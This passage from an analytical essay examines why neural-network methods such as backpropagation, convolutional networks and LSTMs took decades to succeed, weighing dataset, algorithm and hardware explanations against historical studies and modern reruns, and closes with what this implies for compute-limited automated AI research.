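| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 17 | Text from Google's web and news pages, 2005 | 0 |
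| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 2010 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor. He hypothesized that the algorithms were often already published, and that progress came when somebody assembled enough good data to use them. He suggested that prioritizing new datasets could speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

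The mean lag for algorithms is sensitive to the dates chosen for just two of the six entries. Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how valuable each possible action is, first appeared in 1989, three years before the date in the table. If we use 1989 for Q-learning and 1979 for convolutional networks, their lags become 26 and 35 years and the mean rises to 20.3 years.

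The opposite choice is to measure each lag from the version that made the method succeed on the kind of task in question. That version was AlexNet in 2012 for convolutional networks on photographs, and deep Q-learning in 2013, which used a neural network to estimate the value of each action, for Q-learning on Atari games. Both lags shrink to two years, and the mean of all six lags falls to 10.8 years. The average can therefore be 11, 18 or 20 years depending on the starting dates chosen, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

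Wissner-Gross's comparison still holds, since even 10.8 years is four times the mean lag for datasets. A more serious problem is that he may not have dated the datasets in the same way.

### Did the datasets get the same treatment?

For five of the six successes, the essay describes the algorithm as a "variant" of an older one and counts from the older one. But it counts Watson's documents from their latest update. Dating the collection from the 2001 opening of Wikipedia, its best-known source, would change that lag from one year to ten. Similarly, most of the Atari games were about 30 years old, but the software that let a learning program play them was new in 2013.

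If we date Watson's text from 2001 and the Atari games from about 1980, the lags are 10 and 35 years, and the mean for datasets rises from 2.7 to 9.7 years, close to the shortest mean for algorithms. Dating datasets this way is harsh, because a game that no program can play is not much use for training. But the algorithms are dated by the same standard, even though a 1989 network for reading zip codes was not much use for recognizing photographs.

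The argument for data is stronger for ImageNet. Researchers had no earlier collection of labelled photographs nearly as large, so the short lag reflects something that had been missing. Google's lag of zero shows very little, because the company gathered the text in the year of its success, and anything a team makes specially for a project will be new when the project succeeds. The same is true of the team's own code, and often of its computers.

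The lag also depends on which algorithm is treated as the main one. DeepMind's Atari program used a convolutional network to interpret the screen, so its algorithm lag could just as well be measured from 1989 or 1979. NegaScout refined a much older method of searching through chess moves. The essay dates chess by this late refinement and image recognition by an early precursor, and different choices would have changed the order of the lags.

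### From years to hardware growth

A common next step is to convert the lag into growth in computing power. If the speed of computers doubles every d years, then over a lag of L years it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

The usual value for d comes from Moore's law, which VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware* describes as a doubling of computer speed roughly every two years. Other evidence suggests faster growth. In *Algorithms Rule Performance*, brianpeiris quotes an estimate, from a report by US presidential advisers, that processors became about 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 2003. That is almost ten doublings in 15 years, so d was about 1.5 years. Schmidhuber's estimate that computing became 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985 implies the same value.

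| Lag | Years | Growth if d = 2 | Growth if d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1960 to 2012 | 52 | 67 million | 27 billion |
| Backpropagation, 1970 to 2012 | 42 | 2.1 million | 268 million |
| Backpropagation, 1986 to 2012 | 26 | 8,200 | 165,000 |
| Backpropagation, 1986 to 1998 | 12 | 64 | 256 |
| Convolutional network, 1979 to 2012 | 33 | 93,000 | 4.2 million |
| Convolutional network, 1989 to 2012 | 23 | 2,900 | 41,000 |
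| LSTM, 1995 to 2015 | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| LSTM, 2005 to 2015 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Because computing power grows exponentially, a moderate change in the chosen date makes an enormous difference to the estimated growth in hardware. Moving backpropagation's date from 1986 to 1970 adds about 60 percent to the lag, but with a doubling time of d = 2 years it multiplies the estimated growth by 256. The doubling time matters nearly as much: for the 42-year lag, changing d from 2 to 1.5 multiplies the estimate by 128. A writer who says that backpropagation had to wait for computers to become "millions of times faster" is assuming a date of 1970 or earlier.

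The formula also describes a general trend, and the machine a particular group used may differ from it. At a doubling every two years, the 60-fold speedup that Schmidhuber reports for DanNet's graphics processors equals almost 12 years of growth. A group can also buy more machines or run them for longer.

The formula also leaves out better software. The presidential advisers cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold improvement, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms. Planning problems may have benefited more than most, but VentureBeat reports that in a survey of 113 groups of algorithms, 43 percent improved at least as fast as hardware on large problems.

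Most importantly, the conversion only restates the number of years in a different unit, so it adds no evidence about causes. Any long delay gives a large factor, whatever the reason. For example, many practitioners had still not heard the advice about LSTM's forget bias after 15 years. Computers became about 180 times faster in that time if d = 2, or 1,000 times faster if d = 1.5, but following the advice meant changing one starting value from 0 to 1, which needed no extra computing power.

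### The methods that are missing

Every method discussed so far eventually succeeded. A method that never succeeds has no date of success, so it has no lag to include in the average. The Boltzmann machine, for example, would not appear in a list like Wissner-Gross's, even though it helped win Hinton a Nobel Prize.

Suppose researchers publish ten methods in 1990. Three succeed after 5, 10 and 20 years, one succeeds after 40, and six never do. Someone who collects success stories in 2016 finds the first three and reports an average lag of under 12 years. By 2031 the fourth has succeeded, and the average is nearly 19. Neither average is a useful forecast for a researcher in 1990, because a method will most likely never succeed. A more informative report would give the share of all ten methods that had succeeded: 10 percent after 5 years, 20 percent after 10 and 30 percent after 20. But this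 requires a list of methods drawn up without knowing which ones worked.

Wissner-Gross's six algorithms all date from 1983 to 1992, while the successes run from 1994 to 2015, so the lags grow with the date of the success, from 10 years for the earliest to 25 and 23 for the last two. The mean lag of 18 years therefore partly reflects when he drew up the list. If he had stopped in 2005, the list would have had only its first three entries, and their mean lag is under 14 years.

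People also search harder for the precursors of famous methods. Historians have searched control theory, chemical engineering and Soviet textbooks for early forms of backpropagation because it became central to AI. Nobody has made a comparable search for precursors of methods that failed, or of the thousands in modest use. The most successful methods therefore tend to end up with the earliest first appearances and the longest measured lags, even if their true lags were no longer than those of other methods.

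The zipper has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) dates the first zipper patent to 1893, the patent on the "modern" zipper to 1913, and the takeoff in sales to the 1930s. It measures the delay from 1913, which is like dating the convolutional network from 1989, when all its parts were in place. Starting from the first patent would add 20 years and roughly double the delay.

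An explicit rule for choosing cases helps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), the survey behind VentureBeat's figures, included a family of algorithms only if at least one of 57 textbooks discussed it. Within each family, an algorithm counted as an improvement if it reduced the growth of the worst-case running time, whether or not anyone used it. The survey found 276 original algorithms and improvements in 113 families. The choice of families still depends on popularity, since textbook authors write about problems and methods that lasted.

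Researchers can also start with the research and follow it forward. SSTI, an American science policy organization, describes Project Retrosight, which examined 29 grant-funded projects on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The project found that basic biomedical research had more academic impact and clinical research had more impact on society. Researchers who start from grants can include work that led nowhere. But the comparison covered 15 to 20 years, and a project resembling Linnainmaa's thesis would have looked like a failure throughout that period.

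Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, set a similar limit in the other direction. He asked research executives in seven American industries what share of their new products and manufacturing processes from 1975 to 1985 would have been at least substantially delayed without recent academic research. The answers averaged 11 percent for products and 9 percent for processes. "Recent" meant within 15 years of the product's introduction, so no lag in the study could be longer than that. Under his rule, even the 1986 *Nature* paper would be too early to count toward AlexNet.

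### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US government agencies measured lags on a much larger scale and reached opposite conclusions about basic research. The Department of Defense began with 20 recent weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. Its teams looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, then traced it back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

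*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events. It classes 91 percent of them as research in technology and 9 percent as science. Basic research directed at an assigned problem took a median of nine years to enter the design of a weapon. Some undirected research took 20 years or more.

That second figure is at the limit of what the study could detect. The teams looked only at contributions made after the Second World War and finished collecting data by July 1967, so an idea with a lag much longer than 20 years could not appear among the events. The report acknowledges that nobody can draw valid conclusions from the project about the long-term value of undirected research. It also says that such research had been of immense value on a scale of 50 years or more, and that the uses of Newton's laws and similar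 theories, if all were counted, would far outnumber the recent events.

The second study, the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), looked back much further. It examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a solid. It found that all five originated in "nonmission" research, done without a particular application in mind.

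TRACES followed some of its histories back to the 1850s. About 70 percent of its events were nonmission research, and about 70 percent of those happened at least 20 years before the innovation. Only 38 percent of the mission-oriented research events happened that early. We can use these figures to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the length of the period studied.

Looking back only 20 years would cut nonmission research's share of the TRACES events found from 70 percent to between 41 and 53 percent. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission, and a team using the shorter period would find 30 percent of those, or 21. The share then depends on the other 30 events. If they were all mission-oriented, the team would find 62 percent of them, or about 19, and the nonmission share would be 53 percent. If all 30 fell within the last 20 years, the share would be 41 percent.

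That is a large drop, but the result is still far above Hindsight's 9 percent, which covers all science, including directed research. The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining gap. Hindsight compared new weapons with older ones that did a similar job, so it tended to pick up engineering improvements. TRACES chose new kinds of device, which were more likely to have originated in science. The two studies also sorted research into different categories.

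Both agencies had an interest in the answer, since one bought weapons and the other paid for basic science. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes the Defense Department's side. He calls its analysis objective and describes the National Science Foundation's studies as "very unscientific" attempts to discredit it in advance. The criticism of TRACES is partly fair, because five famous innovations are a small and favorable sample. But Hindsight also studied only successes. Its final report defends this partly on the ground that failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but produced much useful technology.

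The Defense Department checked whether its method gave consistent results by having two teams study the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40 percent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 percent of the other team's events. This overlap suggests that the investigators were careful, but the comparison couldn't reveal a bias in rules that both teams followed or correct for gaps in the records. The team that studied the Minuteman II missile reported that companies were happy to document their contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the time, the files or the motive.

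Hindsight's rule for novelty also shortened its lags. An idea counted as new if the people around the inventor thought it was, even if somebody else had already had it, because the project was studying what conditions helped researchers produce useful work. A lag could therefore be measured from any rediscovery. Under this rule, the lag for backpropagation could start with Rumelhart's work in 1982 and leave out Linnainmaa's earlier work.

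A team tracing AlexNet using the Hindsight method would look back no further than 1992, so it could not report a lag of more than 20 years. It would find the graphics processors, the ImageNet photographs and dropout, but not backpropagation or the convolutional network. The same team could use the TRACES method to go back past Kelley's 1960 paper to Cauchy's gradient descent of 1847 and report a lag of 165 years.

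## Was computing power what held the methods back?

The fact that computers got faster during a lag doesn't show that slow computers caused it. A better test is to run old methods on new machines and new methods on old ones, which several people have now done.

### What the explanation predicts

*More than MACs* (2025) gives a typical version of the compute explanation, in which backpropagation existed by 1976 but training neural networks became practical only with large parallel computers and datasets. It borrows Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it happens to suit the available machines. On this view, neural networks won because they suited graphics processors.

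The explanation includes both computers and data, so a test has to separate them. If only computing power was missing, old methods should succeed on new machines with no other changes, and modern methods should do hardly any better than old ones on old machines.

Running the same program on a faster computer only gives the same answer sooner, so a fair test of an old method has to use the extra speed to train for longer or to train a larger network.

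### The 1989 digit network on a 2022 laptop

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 zip code network and trained it on a laptop. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* turns his project into exercises others can repeat.

The original training made 23 passes through 7,291 images and took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's MacBook Air did the same work in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using its graphics processor. He thought a large graphics processor could train the network about 100 times faster still if the program handled many images at once.

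The rerun only approximated the original. Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so he drew the same number of digits at random from the MNIST set and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. The 1989 paper did not explain how two of the layers were connected, and the formula for the starting weights seemed garbled in his copy, so he guessed both. He also used a simpler training rule. His network misread 4.09 percent of 2,007 test digits, compared with 5 percent in the original, but the difference means little because the digits were not the same.

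Karpathy then tried training the rebuilt network for longer, which barely helped. Changing the recipe helped much more.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a different measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Also with a newer training rule | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Also with randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
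| Rebuilt 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the newer techniques, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The newer training rule adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Shifting each image by up to one pixel gave the network more varied examples. The simpler units, which AlexNet also used, made little difference by themselves, so Karpathy credited most of the last improvement to dropout.

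Together the newer techniques cut the error rate by about 60 percent without enlarging the network. They needed 80 passes through the training data instead of 23, and Karpathy estimated that training would take almost four times as long. In 1989 that would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three, which would have been feasible for an industrial laboratory. On this task, the newer techniques would have greatly reduced the error rate even on a 1989 computer, contrary to the compute explanation.

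The improvement from extra data depended more on computing power than it appears. Karpathy trained on the 50,000 images for 100 passes, or 5 million presentations, 30 times as many as in 1989. This would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. He might have got much of the benefit from fewer passes, but someone with seven times as much data in 1989 would still have needed more computing time to use it.

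With only 2,007 test digits, chance alone could easily change a count of 82 mistakes by about nine. The difference between 4.09 and 4.38 percent is therefore not meaningful, but the drop to 1.59 percent clearly is. Karpathy also judged each change by its effect on the test digits, which probably makes the final error rates slightly too low.

The bigger limitation is the task, because a network with 9,760 weights can learn to recognize ten digits but not a thousand kinds of object. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to progress further. He also noted that some later inventions, including residual connections, only become useful in much larger networks.

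### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

The best example of an old method succeeding on new hardware came from Schmidhuber's group. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain deep networks did not work or just needed more training time. They wrote that few people could find out, because training a large network could take weeks or months on an ordinary computer.

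They trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers on MNIST, using no convolutional layers and no preliminary training without labels. The best had 12.11 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on a computer with one graphics card. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods, which were more complicated. A plain network had at least equaled the specialized ones, which many researchers had thought impossible, though the difference of four or five mistakes could be luck.

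The card ran the training calculations 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. Without it, training the best network would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues also estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested such networks on MNIST in the 1990s. At that speed, the same training would have taken more than ten years.

However, the group's networks took less than two hours, not the full 114.5, to reach an error rate below 1 percent. The same training would have taken about three days on an ordinary processor in 2010 and a little over two months on one from the late 1990s. A group in 1998 could therefore have shown that plain deep networks worked well, if it had known the right settings and been willing to risk two months on a single run.

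The training method had also changed since 1986. Before each pass, the program rotated, stretched and distorted the training digits, partly to imitate small movements of the hand. The elastic distortions came from a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard and colleagues. The step size shrank steadily from a thousandth to a millionth, and the units used a scaled S-shaped function that LeCun's group had described in 1998. The MNIST dataset dates from the 1990s. Until Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools in 2007, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on a graphics card.

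Cireşan and colleagues said the distortions let such large networks handle new digits, because the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. They did not report a network trained without distortions, so we can't tell how well the older method would have done on the same hardware. Distorting images also uses computing power to make up for limited data. A program can produce endless new versions of 60,000 digits, but they only help if the computer is fast enough to train on them.

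They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". The experiment supports this for plain deep networks, but less decisively than the paper's phrase "good old" backpropagation implies.

### A Transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

*ATTN/11* (2026), by the programmer dbrll, describes training a Transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The model had 1,216 weights and took five and a half minutes to learn to reverse a row of eight digits. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reported that it fits in 32 kilobytes of memory.

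The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours on the same machine. dbrll then gave each layer its own step size and rewrote the program to use low-precision arithmetic and tables of precomputed values. Training fell from 1,500 steps to 350, and each step became about 16 times faster. Overall, training became about 70 times faster with no change in hardware.

Another enthusiast has run the program on a 47-year-old PDP-11, according to *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP-11* in Tom's Hardware. In *MacMind*, hammer32 trained a Transformer of the same size on a 1989 Macintosh. The model learned a fixed rule for reordering positions, the first step of a common signal-processing calculation.

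These projects show that a design from 2017 could have learned something on much older machines. But reversing eight digits takes one line of ordinary code, so the task would not have justified buying a computer in the 1970s. dbrll also already knew that Transformers work, and checked the arithmetic in a modern programming system before writing the final version. A researcher in the 1970s would have had to pick this design out from many bad ones, with each attempt taking up to six and a half hours.

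### Old gated networks with seven billion parameters

The reverse experiment is to train an old design at modern scale. This is hard to do with LSTM because its steps have to run in order.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) got around this with Newton's method, an old mathematical technique. If hₜ is the network's state at step t and xₜ is the input, an ordinary program computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) one step at a time. ParaRNN instead starts with a guess for every state in the sequence. In each round, it measures how far each state is from the value that the previous one implies, then corrects all the states together. In the worst case this could take as many rounds as there are steps, but three were enough in the paper's tests. The method was up to 665 times faster than processing the steps in order.

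The Apple group then trained language models with about seven billion parameters. The LSTM version reached a perplexity of 9.16 (lower is better) and the GRU version 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a newer recurrent design. Results on other language tests were more mixed. For example, the Transformer beat both the LSTM and the GRU on a common test of reasoning about pronouns.

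Danieli and colleagues changed the LSTM and GRU that people used in 2014 by removing most of the connections inside the cells, so that each stored number depended directly only on its own past. They also tied the LSTM's input and forget gates together and built the rest of the model from modern Transformer parts, plus convolutional and gated layers from Mamba that the competing Transformer lacked. Much of the speed came from a better algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that gated recurrence can work at this scale, but not that the 2014 designs only needed faster machines.

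Recent cost comparisons combine the effects of hardware and recipe in the same way. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training the language model GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that he could now train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. If computers had doubled in speed every two years, they would have become only 11 times faster, or 25 times faster with a doubling every 18 months. AI chips may have improved faster, but Karpathy also used many improvements to the recipe. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the 2019 program on the new chips.

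### What did people at the time blame?

Minsky's remark that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow gives only limited support to the compute explanation. According to the interview Liu quotes, he thought backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Asked if he had considered it impractical because of the computation required, he answered "Yes, but also", and described how such methods get stuck in local minima. A faster computer would have shortened the computation, but Minsky did not expect it to solve the problem of local minima.

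Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on a critical book about perceptrons, wrote in 1988 that the influential new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He had a reason to stress how small the computers were, because he was arguing that neural networks had succeeded only on toy problems and might fail on realistic ones.

The arithmetic mostly supports Papert. Training the 1986 symmetry network took fewer than four million multiplications, which a computer doing a thousand a second would have finished in a little over an hour. *XORTRAN*, by rahen, is a backpropagation program for the IBM 1130, a computer from 1965. It learns to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a classic task that needs hidden units. Training is expected to take about 30 minutes, although nobody has confirmed this on a working machine. "With ease" is still an exaggeration,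 because someone who did not know good settings would have needed many runs.

Hinton has listed different causes for the long wait for deep networks on different occasions. In a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he blamed slow computers, small datasets and poor starting weights. Course slides from the University of Waterloo quote a list of his that adds a fourth cause, the wrong kind of function in the units. Hinton did not mention computer speed in the summary of another talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*.

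| Where Hinton gave his reasons | Computers | Labelled data | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 lecture | Thousands of times too slow | Hundreds of times too small | Starting weights usually too small |
| University of Waterloo slides | Millions of times too slow | Thousands of times too small | Poor starting weights, wrong function |
| Summary of another talk | Not mentioned | Too hard to get | Weights hard to optimize |

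His estimate for computers therefore ranges from thousands to millions. Between 1986 and 2012, doubling every two years gives a factor of about 8,000, while a factor of a million would require doubling roughly every 16 months. The talk that left out speed promoted a way to train networks first on unlabelled data, and this method was meant to solve the two problems mentioned there.

These are informed opinions, but Hinton had no measurements of how much each cause contributed. He was also imprecise about the history in his lecture, dating the group's invention of backpropagation to 1981, a year earlier than Rumelhart did.

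The same lecture contains better evidence from the period. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, made a bet with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of a rival method called the support vector machine. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained by backpropagation worked, while Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. According to Hinton, both were wrong. Neither bet was about faster computers, which suggests that even experts didn't consider computing power the deciding factor.

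Hinton also recalled that support vector machines took less expertise to use and gave repeatable results. If researchers chose them for that reason, the lack of an easy, reliable training procedure held backpropagation back.

Danny Hillis founded Thinking Machines in the 1980s to build computers with thousands of processors, with neural networks in mind. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that people did use the company's machine for neural networks, but that it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". His account is useful support for the compute explanation because he had no neural network method to defend, although he too was judging from what later succeeded.

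### The search for a recipe also uses computing power

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training deep networks in the 1980s and 1990s as both finicky and computationally expensive. These problems make each other worse. A finicky method needs many trial runs, so the time it takes to find good settings is:

search time = number of runs × time per run

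If it takes 100 runs to find a recipe like Karpathy's, the search takes two and a half hours on his laptop, at 90 seconds a run. On the 1989 workstation it takes 300 days at three days a run, or more than three years at 12 days a run. The improved recipe would have run well enough on the old machine, but finding it there could have been very slow.

This makes the argument about dates circular. If we date the usable recipe for photographs to 2012, the method succeeded at once and computing power seems unimportant. But researchers may have spent years waiting for machines that could run the experiments behind the recipe, and the late date counts that wait as part of the invention. If we instead count from Linnainmaa's thesis, we risk blaming slow computers for all 42 years, even though hardly anyone in the field knew of the method for some of that time, and nobody had enough labelled photographs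 for much of it.

We also shouldn't assume that every missing technique was missing for lack of experiments, because then no evidence could count against the compute explanation. Instead, we should ask whether testing a particular technique would have taken too much computing at the time. Karpathy tested shifting the digits by one pixel using 60 passes, which would have taken about eight days in 1989. Anyone who thought of trying it then could have done so without a faster computer.

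Analysis can lead to the same conclusion as a large search, as it did for the LSTM's forget gate. Greff and colleagues found that the gate was important in tests that took 15 processor-years. If computers doubled in speed every two years, those tests would have taken more than 7,000 processor-years in 1997. But by 2000, Gers and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion by analyzing how the cell failed.

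Faster computers can also make up for a poor training method, up to a point. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation worked in deep networks if they chose the starting weights carefully. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues used ordinary random weights and trained for longer. But Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, discussing a talk by Ilya Sutskever, warns that bad starting weights can limit a network's final performance even with perfect data and equipment.

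### Backpropagation

Computing power was at most a minor obstacle to the first demonstrations of backpropagation. The 1986 tasks were small enough to run on computers from around 1970. Faster machines would have made the method easier to explore, which might have brought the demonstrations forward by a few years, but they would not have given Linnainmaa the idea of trying it on a neural network.

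Slow computers were a major cause of delay for deep networks after 1986, and possibly the main one. Reproducing the best 2010 result on a 1990s processor would have taken over ten years, but a respectable result would have taken about two months. Some of the delay therefore came from researchers not knowing that the attempt was worthwhile.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks could read digits despite slow computers. Training took three days in 1989, and banks were using the technology by the mid-1990s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's claim that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States.

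Computing power did hold back networks that classified photographs. The 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiplications to process one image. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and used each at least once per image, so it needed at least 900 times as many. It was also trained on about 165 times as many images. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, a single pass through them would have taken at least 55 years. No demonstrated improvement to the recipe would have made AlexNet practical on that machine.

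A fast enough computer would not have been sufficient either, because researchers also needed a large set of labelled images. Fei-Fei Li's team, which built ImageNet, calculated that Princeton students would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two years. The images came from the web. A researcher in 1995 with a 2012 graphics card would still have lacked both the images and the workers to label them.

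For photographs, convolutional networks needed both computing power and data. Researchers had ImageNet and programmable graphics cards by 2010, yet support vector machines won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. Graphics cards were still improving, so hardware may explain part of this last two-year delay. But someone also had to believe that a convolutional network was worth entering, write an efficient program for it and work out how to train it.

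### Gated recurrence

A lack of computing power explains the early history of the LSTM least well. The networks of 1997 were small, and neither adding the forget gate nor choosing a better starting value for it required a faster machine, although longer training could sometimes make up for a bad starting value.

The main obstacle to using recurrent networks for large language models was that each step had to wait for the previous one. More processors could not remove this obstacle, and ParaRNN needed both a new algorithm and simpler cells to get around it. The role of hardware is harder to judge between 2005 and 2015, when LSTM went from laboratory speech tests to Google's products. Training the 2005 version on Google's 2015 speech data, first on 2005 computers and then on 2015 ones, would show how much of that delay was due to hardware.

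## What can these lags say about AI research limited by compute?

AI companies now use their own models to do AI research, and forecasters disagree about how much this will speed up progress. Even if AI systems could easily supply many good research ideas, testing them would still take compute, the processing power available for training networks and running experiments. If testing is the slow part, more ideas will change little until there are more chips.

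The lags in the history of neural networks suggest different answers about whether ideas or compute limited progress, depending on the date we count from. If we count from Linnainmaa's thesis or the Neocognitron, ideas seem plentiful and compute scarce, because the methods were in print for decades before machines could use them fully. More ideas would only have added to the methods waiting for hardware. If we count from the latest dates for a usable recipe, success followed within about two years, so researchers seem to have lacked the recipe rather than the hardware. AI systems might have found it sooner. But people find recipes largely by experiment, which takes compute, so we also have to ask whether better researchers could have managed with fewer experiments.

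### The case for rapid acceleration

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. In a "software-driven intelligence explosion", this loop would compress years of progress into months or less without any new chips.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If nothing else limited progress, these values would make it ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. The estimates come from Ho and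 Whitfill (2025), who warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize.

Estimates of r may contain the same mistake as explanations of lags. They attribute efficiency gains to the researchers working at the time, but companies were also training much larger models during those years. If some of the gains came from the larger models, the estimates are too high.

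### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data and other untested improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, which still left a 290-fold gap.

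Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. Apart from a fixed amount of error that no training could remove, the error fell with compute C in proportion to:

C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

C^(−0.093) for the Transformer

To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. At the scale of 2023's models, the switch to the Transformer gave an estimated 352-fold gain.

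A second gain also grew with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. A 2022 study that trained a model called Chinchilla showed that the rule assigned too little compute to text, and correcting this raised efficiency by another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. That total comes from the newer version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues; their conference abstract gave 6,930. In the newer version, the two scale-dependent changes account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings in efficiency.

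The totals are fragile because they rest on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extended results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data, which the experiments did not vary. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Other studies found gains of 7 or 20 times that kept growing with compute.

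### The choice of reference algorithm

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example of how scale can distort measurements of algorithmic progress. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger Transformers until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models got bigger, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, even though nobody had changed the algorithm.

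Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much the efficiency growth of mixture-of-experts Transformers depends on the model they are compared with. When these Transformers get more compute every year, their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but by 0 percent relative to ordinary Transformers.

The choice of invention date has a similar effect on lags, since an earlier date raises the estimated growth in hardware. An old reference algorithm makes ideas look more productive, because gains from larger training runs get counted as gains from ideas. An early invention date instead makes hardware look more important, because the lag can include years when hardly anyone knew of the method, and slow computers then get counted as the cause of that delay.

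### Would small experiments have been enough?

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson considers it a key question whether the most important improvements show up in small models. The two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified suggest different answers.

The Transformer was already far better than the LSTM in tests that used about 10^15 operations, so researchers could have recognized its value without a huge budget. But a test of that size is small only by recent standards. It would have taken more than a century at the speed at which LeCun's group trained the 1989 zip code network, and would take about two weeks at the speed of Karpathy's 2022 laptop.

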